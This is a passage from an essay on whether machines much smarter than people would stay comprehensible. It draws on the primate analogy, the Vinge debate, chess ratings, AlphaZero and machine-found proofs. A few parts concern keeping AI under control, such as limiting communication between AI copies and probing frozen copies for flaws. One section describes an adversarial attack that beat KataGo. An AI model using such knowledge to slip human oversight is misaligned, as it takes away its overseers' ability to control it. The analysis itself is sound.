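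Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the same case in more detail in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind. A language model can take in several books in seconds. More computing power lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Its owners can copy everything it has learned, stop it, and restart it years later. Copies of the same network can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes training makes to their weights. The researchers think it plausible that the culture of such machines would eventually develop much faster than human culture.

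Henrich's model of the loss of skills in Tasmania shows how much exact copying could matter. In the model, learners imitate the best performer, a typical attempt falls short by α, and β measures how widely attempts vary. If β is 1 and α is 8, a group of 1,000 learners loses about 0.5 in skill each generation, because its best attempt exceeds the typical one by only about 7.5 (ln 1,000 + 0.577). If each learner could instead start as a perfect copy of the best performer, α would be zero and the group would gain about 7.5 each generation. That gain depends on the copies trying different things, because if they all did the same thing, β would also be zero and the skill level wouldn't change.

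Genewein and colleagues also report an objection from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He argues that people can express only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads, so they must compress their experience into abstract ideas. Machines that exchange data freely may not need such ideas and may never form them. If Lawrence is right, a culture of machines could be very good at spreading skills but poor at producing explanations, so even its own members would find its products harder to comprehend.

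Vinge doubted that speed alone would open a gap like the one between humans and animals. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Yet speed could leave people behind even without a new kind of thought. One participant in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines waking for one day each month while everyone else carries on. After a few days awake, the sleeper would be overwhelmed by all that had happened, though any one event would be easy to explain. This is Wiener's worry that comprehension will arrive too late, which differs from the chimpanzee's problem.

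Machines' clearest existing advantage is breadth of knowledge. No person could read more than a small fraction of the text used to train a large language model. A system with expert knowledge of every field could notice at once that a result in one field solves a problem in another, whereas people may take decades. But as another participant remarks, the knowledge came from humans. Someone in 1950 with today's computers and programs but no internet to train on might not have achieved much.

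Control depends partly on whether a machine's advantage lies in each mind or in how many minds work together. *How Smart Are Humans?* accepts that copying and speed alone would eventually let machines win. But if each machine is only somewhat more intelligent than a person, people could keep the copies from communicating freely and still get useful work from them. A critic replied that a group of machines far cleverer than any human group would be as hard to oversee as one brilliant machine. The author agreed, so people would have to restrict communication before the machines formed such a group.

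### Tools and institutions

Several critics conclude that intelligence explains less of human power than the analogy assumes, because that power has grown enormously without much change in human brains. David Chapman, in a passage of *Better without AI* that a reader quotes beneath gjm's post, complains that writers on AI risk rarely examine how superintelligence would produce superpowers. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that greater innate intelligence almost certainly played no part in the growth of their power since the industrial revolution.

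Chapman overstates the early part of this history, as the settlement of Australia shows, but his account of the industrial revolution is better supported. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They write that modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense superintelligent compared with humans before technology, though the two are biologically almost the same. They prefer to focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence, and they expect people to keep gaining power by using AI.

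On this view, the proper comparison is between a machine and people who have machines of their own. Genewein and colleagues found that this makes superintelligence hard to define, because people who may use any tool can match a superintelligent machine by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore set a fixed standard under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. People can use most of the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees have never been able to narrow their gap with humans by picking up human tools.

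Chollet, who puts the case most strongly, argues that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people, books and computers, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". If brains were what mattered, he argues, the people with the highest IQs would have taken over the world. He says civilisation as a whole will produce superhuman AI, and concludes that no single AI will be able to produce a better one alone, any more than a single person could.

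In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that people differ too little from one another for the failures of geniuses to prove anything. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, and it could not have contained a complex new mechanism that others lacked. If such a mechanism needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten. Their children would mostly lose the combination, so selection could hardly build it up. Complicated mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal in a species, but a machine does not have to be a slight variation on human minds.

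Yudkowsky also argues that one mind can sometimes outdo the efforts of many. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four strong young players. Talking is a slow way to combine brains, and a thousand brains do not make a mind a thousand times as good. However, the game was close, and majority voting is among the worst ways to organise a group. Engineers who design an airliner divide up work that no genius could do alone.

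These objections do not rule out machines using tools, and a language model starts with much of what people have written down. But a machine cannot acquire a laboratory, a bank account or the authority to sign a contract just by reading about it, because these depend on other people's cooperation. Warwick admitted in 1997 that intelligent networks with no means of acting physically would be limited to running banks, stock exchanges and trade. Those roles carry considerable power, but people would have to grant them to the networks.

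### One scale or many

The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that intelligence can be ranked on a single line, with apes below people and machines above them. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer, rejects this ranking in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He argues that nobody can rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In his view, intelligence consists of many abilities, each with its own limit, and future machines will think differently from people rather than simply better.

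Chollet supported a similar view with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems does better than chance on average over all possible problems. He inferred that general intelligence does not exist and that every mind is specialised for its own surroundings.

Yudkowsky answered with a coin that may be biased. An eighteenth-century formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of heads on the next toss from the numbers of heads and tails so far:

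chance of heads = (heads + 1) / (heads + tails + 2).

Before the first toss, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule soon does almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start, whatever the bias is, so it is more general than a fixed guess of 73%. A person is more general still, because they can see the pattern in a long run of alternating heads and tails, where the rule still puts the chance of heads at about a half.

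The theorem averages over every possible sequence, including those in which a thousand heads tell you nothing about the next toss. No method can succeed in a world like that. In a world with regularities, some methods work in more situations than others, and minds can differ in generality even if they can't all be ranked on a single list. Yudkowsky gives the example that people, unlike octopuses, can work on the moon.

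*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies directly to Kelly. It grants that no mind can be best at everything, but says that only the skills for predicting and influencing the world matter to the argument. A machine might be worse than people at many human kinds of thinking and still be dangerous. Kelly had asked for evidence that humans are not already near the maximum. The essay answers that the human brain is a compromise between thinking and many other demands. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on limited energy, and the neurons of the cortex are already almost small enough to start firing at random. Evolution also rewarded people for being liked, which is sometimes easier than being right. A computer faces none of these constraints, though it has others.

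Part of the argument about specialisation is out of date. In 2017, Chollet was right that AI systems were good only at narrow tasks such as playing Go or sorting images. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, leading AI systems had proved a result about the equations of fluid flow, translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

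Kelly's better point is that progress also requires experiments. He calls the belief that more intelligence is enough "thinkism." Nobody can learn how cells age just by reading the existing research and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Ashby's rule that selection needs information leads to the same conclusion.

If Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, the analogy with primates is a much weaker argument about the power of machines. But his view gives no reason to expect that we will understand them. He expects machines to think in alien ways and considers this their main advantage, and his list of possible minds includes one "whose logic is not understandable to us". A much faster version of a human mind may be easier for a person to follow than a mind that is no better than ours but works on unfamiliar principles.

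### The room above the best human

People who picture intelligence as a line often put the least intelligent person and Einstein close together, with a vast stretch above them for machines. Vinding checks this picture against chess, where players are rated on a common scale, Elo. Beginners start at around 300, experts are a little above 2,000, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would rate about 3,600. The best human would then be more than 2,500 points above a beginner and about 700 below perfection.

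Elo ratings describe expected results, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. If d is the difference between two ratings,

weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

For a gap of 700 points, the best human's expected score against a perfect player is about 1.7%. For the exact gap of 718 it is 1.6%, close to the 1.5% that Vinding gives. That is roughly one draw in every 30 games, with the rest lost. A beginner playing Carlsen could expect one point in nearly three million games.

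Chess programs have already exceeded the ceiling of 3,600. By late 2024, Stockfish was rated about 3,640 in the slower games of the volunteer-run Computer Chess Rating Lists and roughly 3,800 in the faster ones. Programs get these ratings by playing each other, so their scale may not match the human one, and nobody can say exactly how far above Carlsen they are. If the true ceiling were 3,800 on the human scale, Carlsen's expected score against a player at that level would fall to about 0.5%, or one draw in 100 games. Vinding's main point would still hold, since the range among humans would remain much larger than the range above them.

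The narrow range at the top is partly a feature of chess. Well-played games usually end in a draw, so a nearly perfect player would lose few games to a perfect one, however much more the perfect player sees. Draws are rare in Go. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, learned Go in three days by playing itself, then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. Go evidently had a lot of room above the best human. Scientific research has no rating scale, and neither game shows how much room there is above the best scientists.

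Ratings also measure only who wins, and in chess a much weaker player can still understand much of what a stronger one does. Carlsen would lose almost every game to Stockfish, but he could follow many of its moves once he had seen the continuation, and grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero's ideas.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero could "waltz past all human knowledge of Go". Later programs that learned in much the same way missed something that amateurs can see. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and gave it access to KataGo's network so that it could compute how KataGo would respond in any position. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though it played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could beat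 it.

The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones formed a ring, then gradually enclosed the ring from outside. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save, and lost all of it at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and, without computer help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo.

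KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In 2024, Pelrine, Gleave and others tested that defence and two of their own. Against the retrained KataGo, a newly trained attacker won 91% of games. The researchers then trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, and a fresh attacker still beat the final defender 81% of the time. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and an attacker won 78% of games against it. Most of the successful attacks were new ways of capturing a ring.

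The stronger player therefore does not always win, even in a game of pure skill. A program can be far better than any human in ordinary play and still have a flaw that a much weaker opponent can exploit repeatedly. The flaw was also hard to fix after it became widely known. Being easy to copy makes machines powerful, but every copy of a program has the same flaws, so a method that defeats one copy can defeat them all.

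But a computer, rather than a skilled human player, found this weakness by playing a huge number of games against a network that could not change in response. As long as people can keep an unchanging copy of a machine, they can try millions of tricks on it and remember the ones that work. Chimpanzees have no such way to test human society. This advantage would help people much less against a machine that was already acting in the world and changing its methods as it went.

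### No primate designed humans

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Max More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level machines. But he granted that after the first superintelligence the next step up should be easier, just as it is easier for people to develop superintelligence than it would be for any animal to create human intelligence.

More's comparison provides no evidence that design gets easier as designers get smarter. No animal has ever tried to create human intelligence, and people had not created superintelligence when More wrote. An ape could not create human intelligence at all, but that doesn't show how the difficulty changes from one capable designer to the next. The comparison also leaves out that each designer, whether animal, human or superintelligence, would have to produce something better than itself, so the task gets harder as the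 designer gets smarter. The comparison can't show whether the designer's ability or the difficulty of the task grows faster.

Russell's phrase about the gorilla's ancestors "creating" the human lineage has a similar weakness, which he acknowledges with the word "accidentally." Those ancestors reproduced, and natural selection shaped some of their descendants into humans over millions of years. Modern gorillas and chimpanzees are our cousins. Their relation to us can show what it is like to live alongside a more capable species, but not whether a mind can design a better mind than itself, because neither they nor those ancestors designed us.

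Natural selection produced human intelligence without comprehension, purpose or any model of what it was making. This is good evidence that intelligence can come from an unintelligent process, as Turing thought when he compared an experimenter's judgement to natural selection. It also supports the claim that people might train a machine more capable than themselves without understanding it.

The evolutionary case does not support the recursive step, however. In the chain that premise 4 describes, each machine takes over its maker's work and does it better. Natural selection still works by variation and survival, and producing humans has not made it any better at designing animals. The pattern of comprehension is also the reverse of what the argument needs, because natural selection understood nothing and humans, after a very long time, came to understand it.

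Kelly's list of possible minds separates abilities that the analogy treats as one. The first kind of mind can imagine a greater mind but can't make it. The second can make a greater mind but can't imagine it. The third can make a greater mind that can't make a greater one itself, and the fourth can make a greater mind that does. If people train a superior machine, they will have shown that they belong to the second kind or the third. They are also the fourth kind only if that machine makes a mind greater than itself.

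People can also examine a machine and reject it before using it, a choice the gorilla's ancestors never had about humans. As Bostrom writes, "we get to make the first move". Training produces much that its makers do not understand, but they still choose the examples and the goal.

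## Whether some designs are beyond human understanding for good

If the primate analogy holds for comprehension, humans would be unable, even in principle, to understand some machine designs. People have long disagreed about whether such designs are possible.

### Goldfish

Vinge gave this idea its best-known form. He wrote that superhuman minds would put "an opaque wall across the future", and he compared people's understanding of such minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an email list then debated it for two weeks.

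Critics had earlier told Vinge mostly that nobody could build a machine equal to a human mind. This time they objected most often to his comparison between people trying to understand a superhuman mind and goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. He argued that a mind that can think abstractly, and that knows a good deal about minds, can work out the general nature of minds far more capable than itself. Vinding quotes this reply with approval because it treats abstract thought as a step that a species takes only once.

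Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have developed many concepts for comparing the minds of people, animals and computers. In a July email titled *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) argued that if superhuman minds are incomprehensible, all this work must have missed the most important concepts because human minds cannot hold them. He found that hard to believe.

Hanson's threshold is plausible, but knowing the general nature of a mind falls far short of comprehending its design. Anyone can learn that a chess program searches through sequences of moves and scores positions, yet specialists still struggle to explain why a particular network rates one move above another. Hanson also thought that some very simple programs of the 1990s could understand almost anything people explained to them in enough detail. Those programs stored statements and drew inferences from them,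 so he was using "understand" in a weak sense.

In the open debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that people could predict a few simple things about superhuman minds even if most of those minds' thinking stayed out of reach. He pointed out that even insects cope with people fairly well. A butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals often saves it from capture, though it has no idea what a net is, and lice and cockroaches thrive in human company.

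The physicist Michael Nielsen gave the name Incomprehensibility Hypothesis to one of the claims he found in Vinge's idea. It holds that once machines dominate every area where human superiority used to matter, people can make no predictions about what follows. Nielsen thought this far too pessimistic, because people can prove limits that bind every machine. In 1982, for example, physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. But he took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and someone can be certain that a machine can't copy an unknown quantum state and still have no idea how the machine works.

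Nick Bostrom distinguished imagining a superhuman life from predicting superhuman behaviour. People might be unable to imagine what such a life felt like, and in that sense they would resemble the goldfish. But anyone who knew a superhuman mind's goals might still be able to predict its behaviour. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. People could predict that it would make a great many benches without following its thinking, and an observer has the same kind of foresight about Deep Blue's games. Such a prediction doesn't settle whether anyone could understand the factories that made the benches.

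Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He made a milder claim instead, that progress driven by superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He had also come to think that a tamer kind of superhuman mind was more plausible. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because its unconscious processes would coordinate vast amounts of information. People could probably talk with such a mind quite easily, but it might not be able to tell them where its best ideas came from, just as people cannot say how they recognise a face.

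Vinge (1998) still held the stronger view, however. Near the end of the debate, in *Singularity*, he thought the coming change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Past technology had stayed within the "innate flexibility of the human mind", and he doubted that this change would. He allowed that people who had enhanced their own minds might adapt to it easily.

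### The argument from computation

Hanson's July email answered a post by Damien Sullivan, who had found a contradiction in the idea of an incomprehensible AI. People who believe that a computer can think usually base that belief on the Church–Turing thesis. If they then expect it to do something that no ordinary computation can do, they are rejecting the thesis they relied on.

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a person following rules with pencil and paper can compute exactly what Turing machines can compute. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives this as the reason some experts regard human intelligence as universal. If a machine's mind is a program, a person could in principle carry out every step of its thinking by hand. He adds that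 the person would need unlimited resources, to match the endless tape.

A language model that uses 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or part of a word. A clerk who did one of these every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than 60,000 years to finish. A million clerks could finish in about three weeks if they could divide the work perfectly, so time alone may not be the most basic problem.

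At the end of those three weeks, the clerks would have the word but would not know why the model had chosen it. The thesis is about carrying out computations, not understanding them. The philosopher John Searle made this gap famous in 1980 with a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules for handling the characters, without learning any Chinese. An encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, *strong uncontainability*, dismisses as trivial the sense in which people could "understand" something by simulating another mind that understands it. Hanson wrote that, given enough people and enough time, "we can compute and understand just about anything important", but the argument from computation supports only the claim about computing.

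The physicist David Deutsch defended both in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers" and argues that such minds differ only in speed and memory, which computers can supply. He also considers a world in which human explanations work only inside a bubble. Anything outside the bubble that affected the inside would make the explanations there fail too. He thinks people who believe in such a limit might as well believe in the supernatural.

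The bubble argument relies on too strict a standard for explanation. Medieval masons could explain why a buttress holds up a wall without knowing about the atomic forces that hold stone together. Their explanation was incomplete but still valid. People might similarly explain a great deal about a world full of opaque machines, such as how much electricity the machines use and what they sell, without being able to explain the machines themselves.

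Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist whom Vinding quotes at length, considers what we can already know about a computer that our descendants might make from the whole solar system. He can calculate how much computing it could do over the lifetime of its star. If there are many such computers around different stars, he knows that the speed of light will delay their messages. Because even a computer this large has finite resources, he expects patterns of information inside it to compete for them, and evolutionary theory describes the parasites and partnerships that would arise. Chimpanzees have no comparable way to describe human politics.

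Naam shows that people would not be in the chimpanzee's position, because they could say many true things about such a computer. But his statements are all about its surroundings and limits. An engineer who knew only a microchip's power supply and signal speed could also make true statements about the chip, but could not repair it.

### Memory and closed minds

Sullivan granted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human mind to hold at once. He compared the difference between a human mind and one that could hold them to the difference between an old computer and a newer one with more memory. He thought only a difference like that between a computer and a wristwatch would justify calling a mind incomprehensible. Hanson proposed sharing the work, since a society can manage things that no member understands alone.

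Experts can share the work of understanding a design when its parts affect each other in only a few ways. Engineers deliberately design airliners like this. Thompson's tone circuit had only 32 working cells, but these formed 496 pairs that could interact, and a design with 1,000 such parts would have nearly half a million. If most of the pairs mattered, no expert could explain one part without knowing about nearly all the others, and a larger team would not help much.

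People deal with complexity mainly by finding shorter ways to describe it. A physicist can usually describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, without tracking every molecule. Some things may have no such summary. Computers have worked out the best play in every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and in some positions the winning side needs more than 500 accurate moves to force mate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through an earlier such solution, of more than 200 moves, and thought that a grandmaster understood it no better than someone who had learned the game the day before.

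These endings are the closest thing in chess to a design that people can never understand. The computer solved them by working backwards from every checkmate and storing the results in a table, which required no understanding. If the moves follow no pattern simpler than the table, no mind can understand them, not even a superhuman one. The primate analogy, by contrast, requires an explanation that a better mind can grasp but people cannot.

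The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that we should expect some explanations to be beyond human understanding. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead to it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. The human brain also evolved, so it would be surprising if it were the first with no such limits. McGinn thought the link between brain and consciousness was a likely example, because people can observe their consciousness only through introspection and their brains only through the senses, and neither method can supply the concept that joins the two.

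Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that a monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot even understand the questions about them. People can state the problem of consciousness clearly, which Dennett took as a reason to doubt that the answer is closed to them. This is a good reply to McGinn's example, but it works less well against closed designs in general, because some of those might involve questions that have never occurred to anyone, just as questions about electrons never occur to a monkey.

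### A dog and an alien

Conitzer distinguishes three levels that AI might reach if recursive self-improvement takes off. At the first, AI is far better than today's systems at tasks such as breaking into computer systems and proving theorems, but it still acts on the physical world only through existing channels. At the second, it runs factories and robots itself and may send out space probes, but people can still understand its reasoning. At the third, it conceives of the world so differently that people see things change around them but can't follow what is happening.

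He compares people at the third level to a dog whose owner cannot decide whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather eat or go to the park, but it has no useful opinion about the two countries. After the move, it will still understand little of what happened and even less of the alternative. People's advice might be just as useless to a machine that sincerely wanted it.

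The dog example can be answered in the same way as the goldfish example, since a dog has no language in which anyone could explain Japan to it. Conitzer's other example, an intelligent alien with no intuitive feel for the mechanics of everyday objects, avoids this weakness. The alien can predict the outcome of any experiment with these objects, presumably by calculation, but may be unable to conceive of the wheel. Conitzer suspects that people are already in a similar position with quantum physics. Physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments, but without a better intuition they may be missing possibilities that the theory allows.

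The alien could have the predictive half of comprehension without the other half. It could calculate what would happen to a given wheel if someone moved the axle, but it might still have no idea why anyone would want a wheel, or which of a million other shapes was worth a calculation. Zhou and Sengupta's radio engineers are in much the same position when they simulate a pattern of metal tiles that a computer has designed.

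However, the example is only about inventing the wheel. If somebody showed the alien a cart, it could calculate that the wheels reduce friction and design a better cart. Physicists with no intuition for quantum mechanics have used its equations to design lasers and develop the theory of quantum computers, so poor intuition has not prevented people from understanding particular quantum devices. Conitzer's point may still apply to devices that nobody has thought of, but there is no way to know how many of those there are.

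He does not know how anyone could argue that AI will reach the second level but not the third.

### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

An earlier piece, *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), also uses the air conditioner that would have baffled people in 1517, but sets the example in the eleventh century. It contrasts the air conditioner with a plan to run river water over the surfaces of a house, which people of the time could have understood.

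An eleventh-century metalworker could have traced the loop of pipe in a sketch of an air conditioner. But no cold water or ice comes into the house, and rubbing parts get hot, so the pump would have seemed to make the house hotter until somebody explained the physics.

*Strong uncontainability* defines a strategy as strongly uncontainable if people would not expect it to succeed even after hearing exactly what it was, unless they also learned further background facts. The definition covers both the metalworker, who needs only a lesson, and the chimpanzee, whom no lesson would help.

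The entry argues from history that people should expect more surprises. People of the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, so it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the true laws of nature. But some fields are so well understood that surprises are unlikely. Chemists know that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, and a superhuman chemist would find the same. The history gives a reason to expect strategies that people will not recognise in advance, but not to expect that those strategies will remain incomprehensible, because people went on to understand every example in it. The entry leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to people even after they had seen them at work.

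### Ideas taken from AlphaZero

Since the 1998 debate, machines have produced designs and ideas that nobody foresaw, and people have tried to understand some of them. The most direct test of whether they can is *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a study that taught AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters. Its result depends on how the researchers chose the ideas. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero's search had chosen with others it had rejected. They looked for a direction that separated the chosen continuation from the rejected ones at every step, using as few of the network's units as possible. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they used only positions in which two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

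This produced many candidate concepts, some of which applied to a single position or restated familiar ideas. The researchers tested each one on a machine before showing any to people. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then sampled 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games, and kept a concept only if the network's activity in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than its activity in human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

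A student network learned the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played the illustrative positions as well as it would have after at least 10,000 rounds of ordinary self-play. The grandmasters first looked for the best moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and became better at finding the kind of move it would play. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

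The researchers judged from the grandmasters' comments that the players had understood the plans as well as found the moves. They concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This is a fair conclusion for the concepts they taught, because many of them combined chess ideas that grandmasters already knew, though in ways that went against traditional principles.

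The conclusion is less secure for the rest of the network. The method would have rejected any concept that was too intricate to teach from examples, as it did the trivial ones, and nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were too intricate. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity, so it would have missed any that the network represents in a more complicated way.

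### An algorithm explained after its discovery

People have explained another machine discovery, Lion, much more completely. Lion is an optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each weight once a training program has worked out which direction reduces the error. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google, describes the search that found it. The search started from a standard optimiser written as a short program, then repeatedly inserted, deleted or altered lines and kept the versions that trained small networks best. The winning program contained redundant lines, which the researchers removed by hand.

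Lion is simple enough to write down. Let w be a weight, g the latest measurement of how the error changes as w increases, and m a running average of earlier measurements. At each step,

change in w = −η × [sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw],

after which the program updates m to 0.99m + 0.01g. The sign is +1 or −1, η sets the size of the step, and λ pulls the weight towards zero. A tiny slope and a steep one therefore produce the same push. Most earlier optimisers made finer distinctions, but Lion often trained networks better and needed less memory.

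Google's researchers had no theory that predicted this rule. Later in 2023, Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu, Kaizhao Liang and Qiang Liu at the University of Texas at Austin worked out what it does. Part of their answer follows from the formula. If λ is 0.1 and a weight has grown to 12, the pull towards zero is 1.2, which outweighs a push of 1 in either direction, so the weight must shrink. Lion therefore keeps every weight between −10 and 10, or in general between −1/λ and 1/λ, and reduces the error within those limits. The Texas researchers proved this for an idealised version of the rule. They also showed that replacing the sign with another function puts a different limit or penalty on the weights.

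This took only months and satisfies both parts of the definition of comprehension, although it doesn't fully explain why Lion beats other optimisers on particular tasks. But the Google team had made Lion easier to understand by searching among short programs in an ordinary programming language. DeepMind's search for a learning rule used a neural network instead, and people understand much less about the rule it found. How well people can understand a discovery depends partly on the form in which they ask the machine to express it.

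### Reading machine proofs

The machine discoveries of October 2026 were harder than Lion, and people had spent decades on some of the problems. Two of them concerned assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain problems. In the 3SUM problem, a program must check whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, it must find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The best known methods took about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second, and researchers had built a large body of theory on the assumption that no method could do substantially better.

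Both assumptions were false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring other overhead. But the result overturned what most specialists believed, and an internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it.

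Strengthening a proof is good evidence of comprehension. Someone who can only check that each line follows from earlier ones does not know which parts could be different. To get a stronger result, a mathematician has to see what each part contributes and predict what changing it would do, as an engineer does with a machine.

The Unique Games Conjecture provides less evidence. It concerns puzzles made of many linked pairs of unknowns, in which choosing a value for one member of a pair fixes the value of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that no efficient program can always tell puzzles in which almost every link can hold at once from those in which almost none can, assuming that certain standard hard problems have no efficient solution. OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October, with a version that a computer can check. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott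 Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Moshkovitz could tell that the construction was new, which a goldfish could not have done, so she must have understood enough of it to compare it with the methods she knew. Her remark does not show how long other specialists will need to learn it, or whether they will be able to use it elsewhere.

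Proofs are also an unusually favourable test of whether humans can understand what an AI produces, because a proof must consist of steps that follow from one another, in a language mathematicians developed to communicate with each other. An AI that writes one has already done part of the explaining. The weights of a trained network, or the design of a new engine, need not take such a form.

### What the explained cases can prove

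People have now explained enough machine discoveries to reject the simplest version of Vinge's comparison, which likens people faced with the products of any more capable mind to goldfish. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, and some players have learned from it. However, ruling out designs that people can never understand would require knowing about discoveries that machines have not made yet.

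If people had studied 20 machine discoveries and explained them all, Laplace's rule of succession would give a chance of 21/22, or about 95%, that they could explain the next one. But the rule assumes that the next discovery comes from the same source as the others. The machines whose discoveries people have explained so far were ahead of people in one field or on one problem, and they worked with human rules, programming languages or mathematics. The argument is about machines several steps further along the chain, which might not do so.

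The reported cases are also a biased sample, because researchers publish the concepts they taught and the algorithms they explained, and seldom write papers about designs they failed to understand. Counting the failures would not show whether some designs are permanently beyond human understanding either, because such a design would look to its investigators like any other hard problem. Sullivan believed that all undamaged human minds, and other thinking beings too, can comprehend the same things, but he added as a corollary that he might never know if he was wrong.

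People can think they have explained a design and still miss a part that is closed to human understanding, just as look-ahead turned out to be only part of how Leela Chess Zero chooses its moves. Researchers can test any explanation by changing the design and comparing the result with their prediction, but they have to do this again for each new design.

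## The step from one design to the next

Premises 4 and 5 together make an argument by induction. A mathematician can prove a statement for every whole number from 1 up by showing that it is true of 1 and that whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next. The argument about machines starts with a machine that designs machines better than people do. The second part is the claim that any such machine can design a better one, and the conclusion is that the series never ends. Mathematicians prove the second part, but for machines it is a claim about engineering, which could be true of the first machine and false of the fifth.

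### Chalmers's argument

Good gave this reasoning in a few lines. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote out the steps so that critics could see which one to deny. He expected people to build a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, then one more intelligent than anyone, then a superintelligence. He defined a superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He added the proviso "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision to stop.

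Whether people can get from a machine that equals them to one that exceeds them depends on how they built the first one. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing doesn't give parents more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software has the same limitation, because a more exact copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Training is more promising, since people can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

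An extendible method produces a chain only if its product takes over the work of improving the method. By contrast, DeepMind could have made AlphaZero stronger without AlphaZero's help, by training it for longer. Chalmers's crucial assumption here is the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

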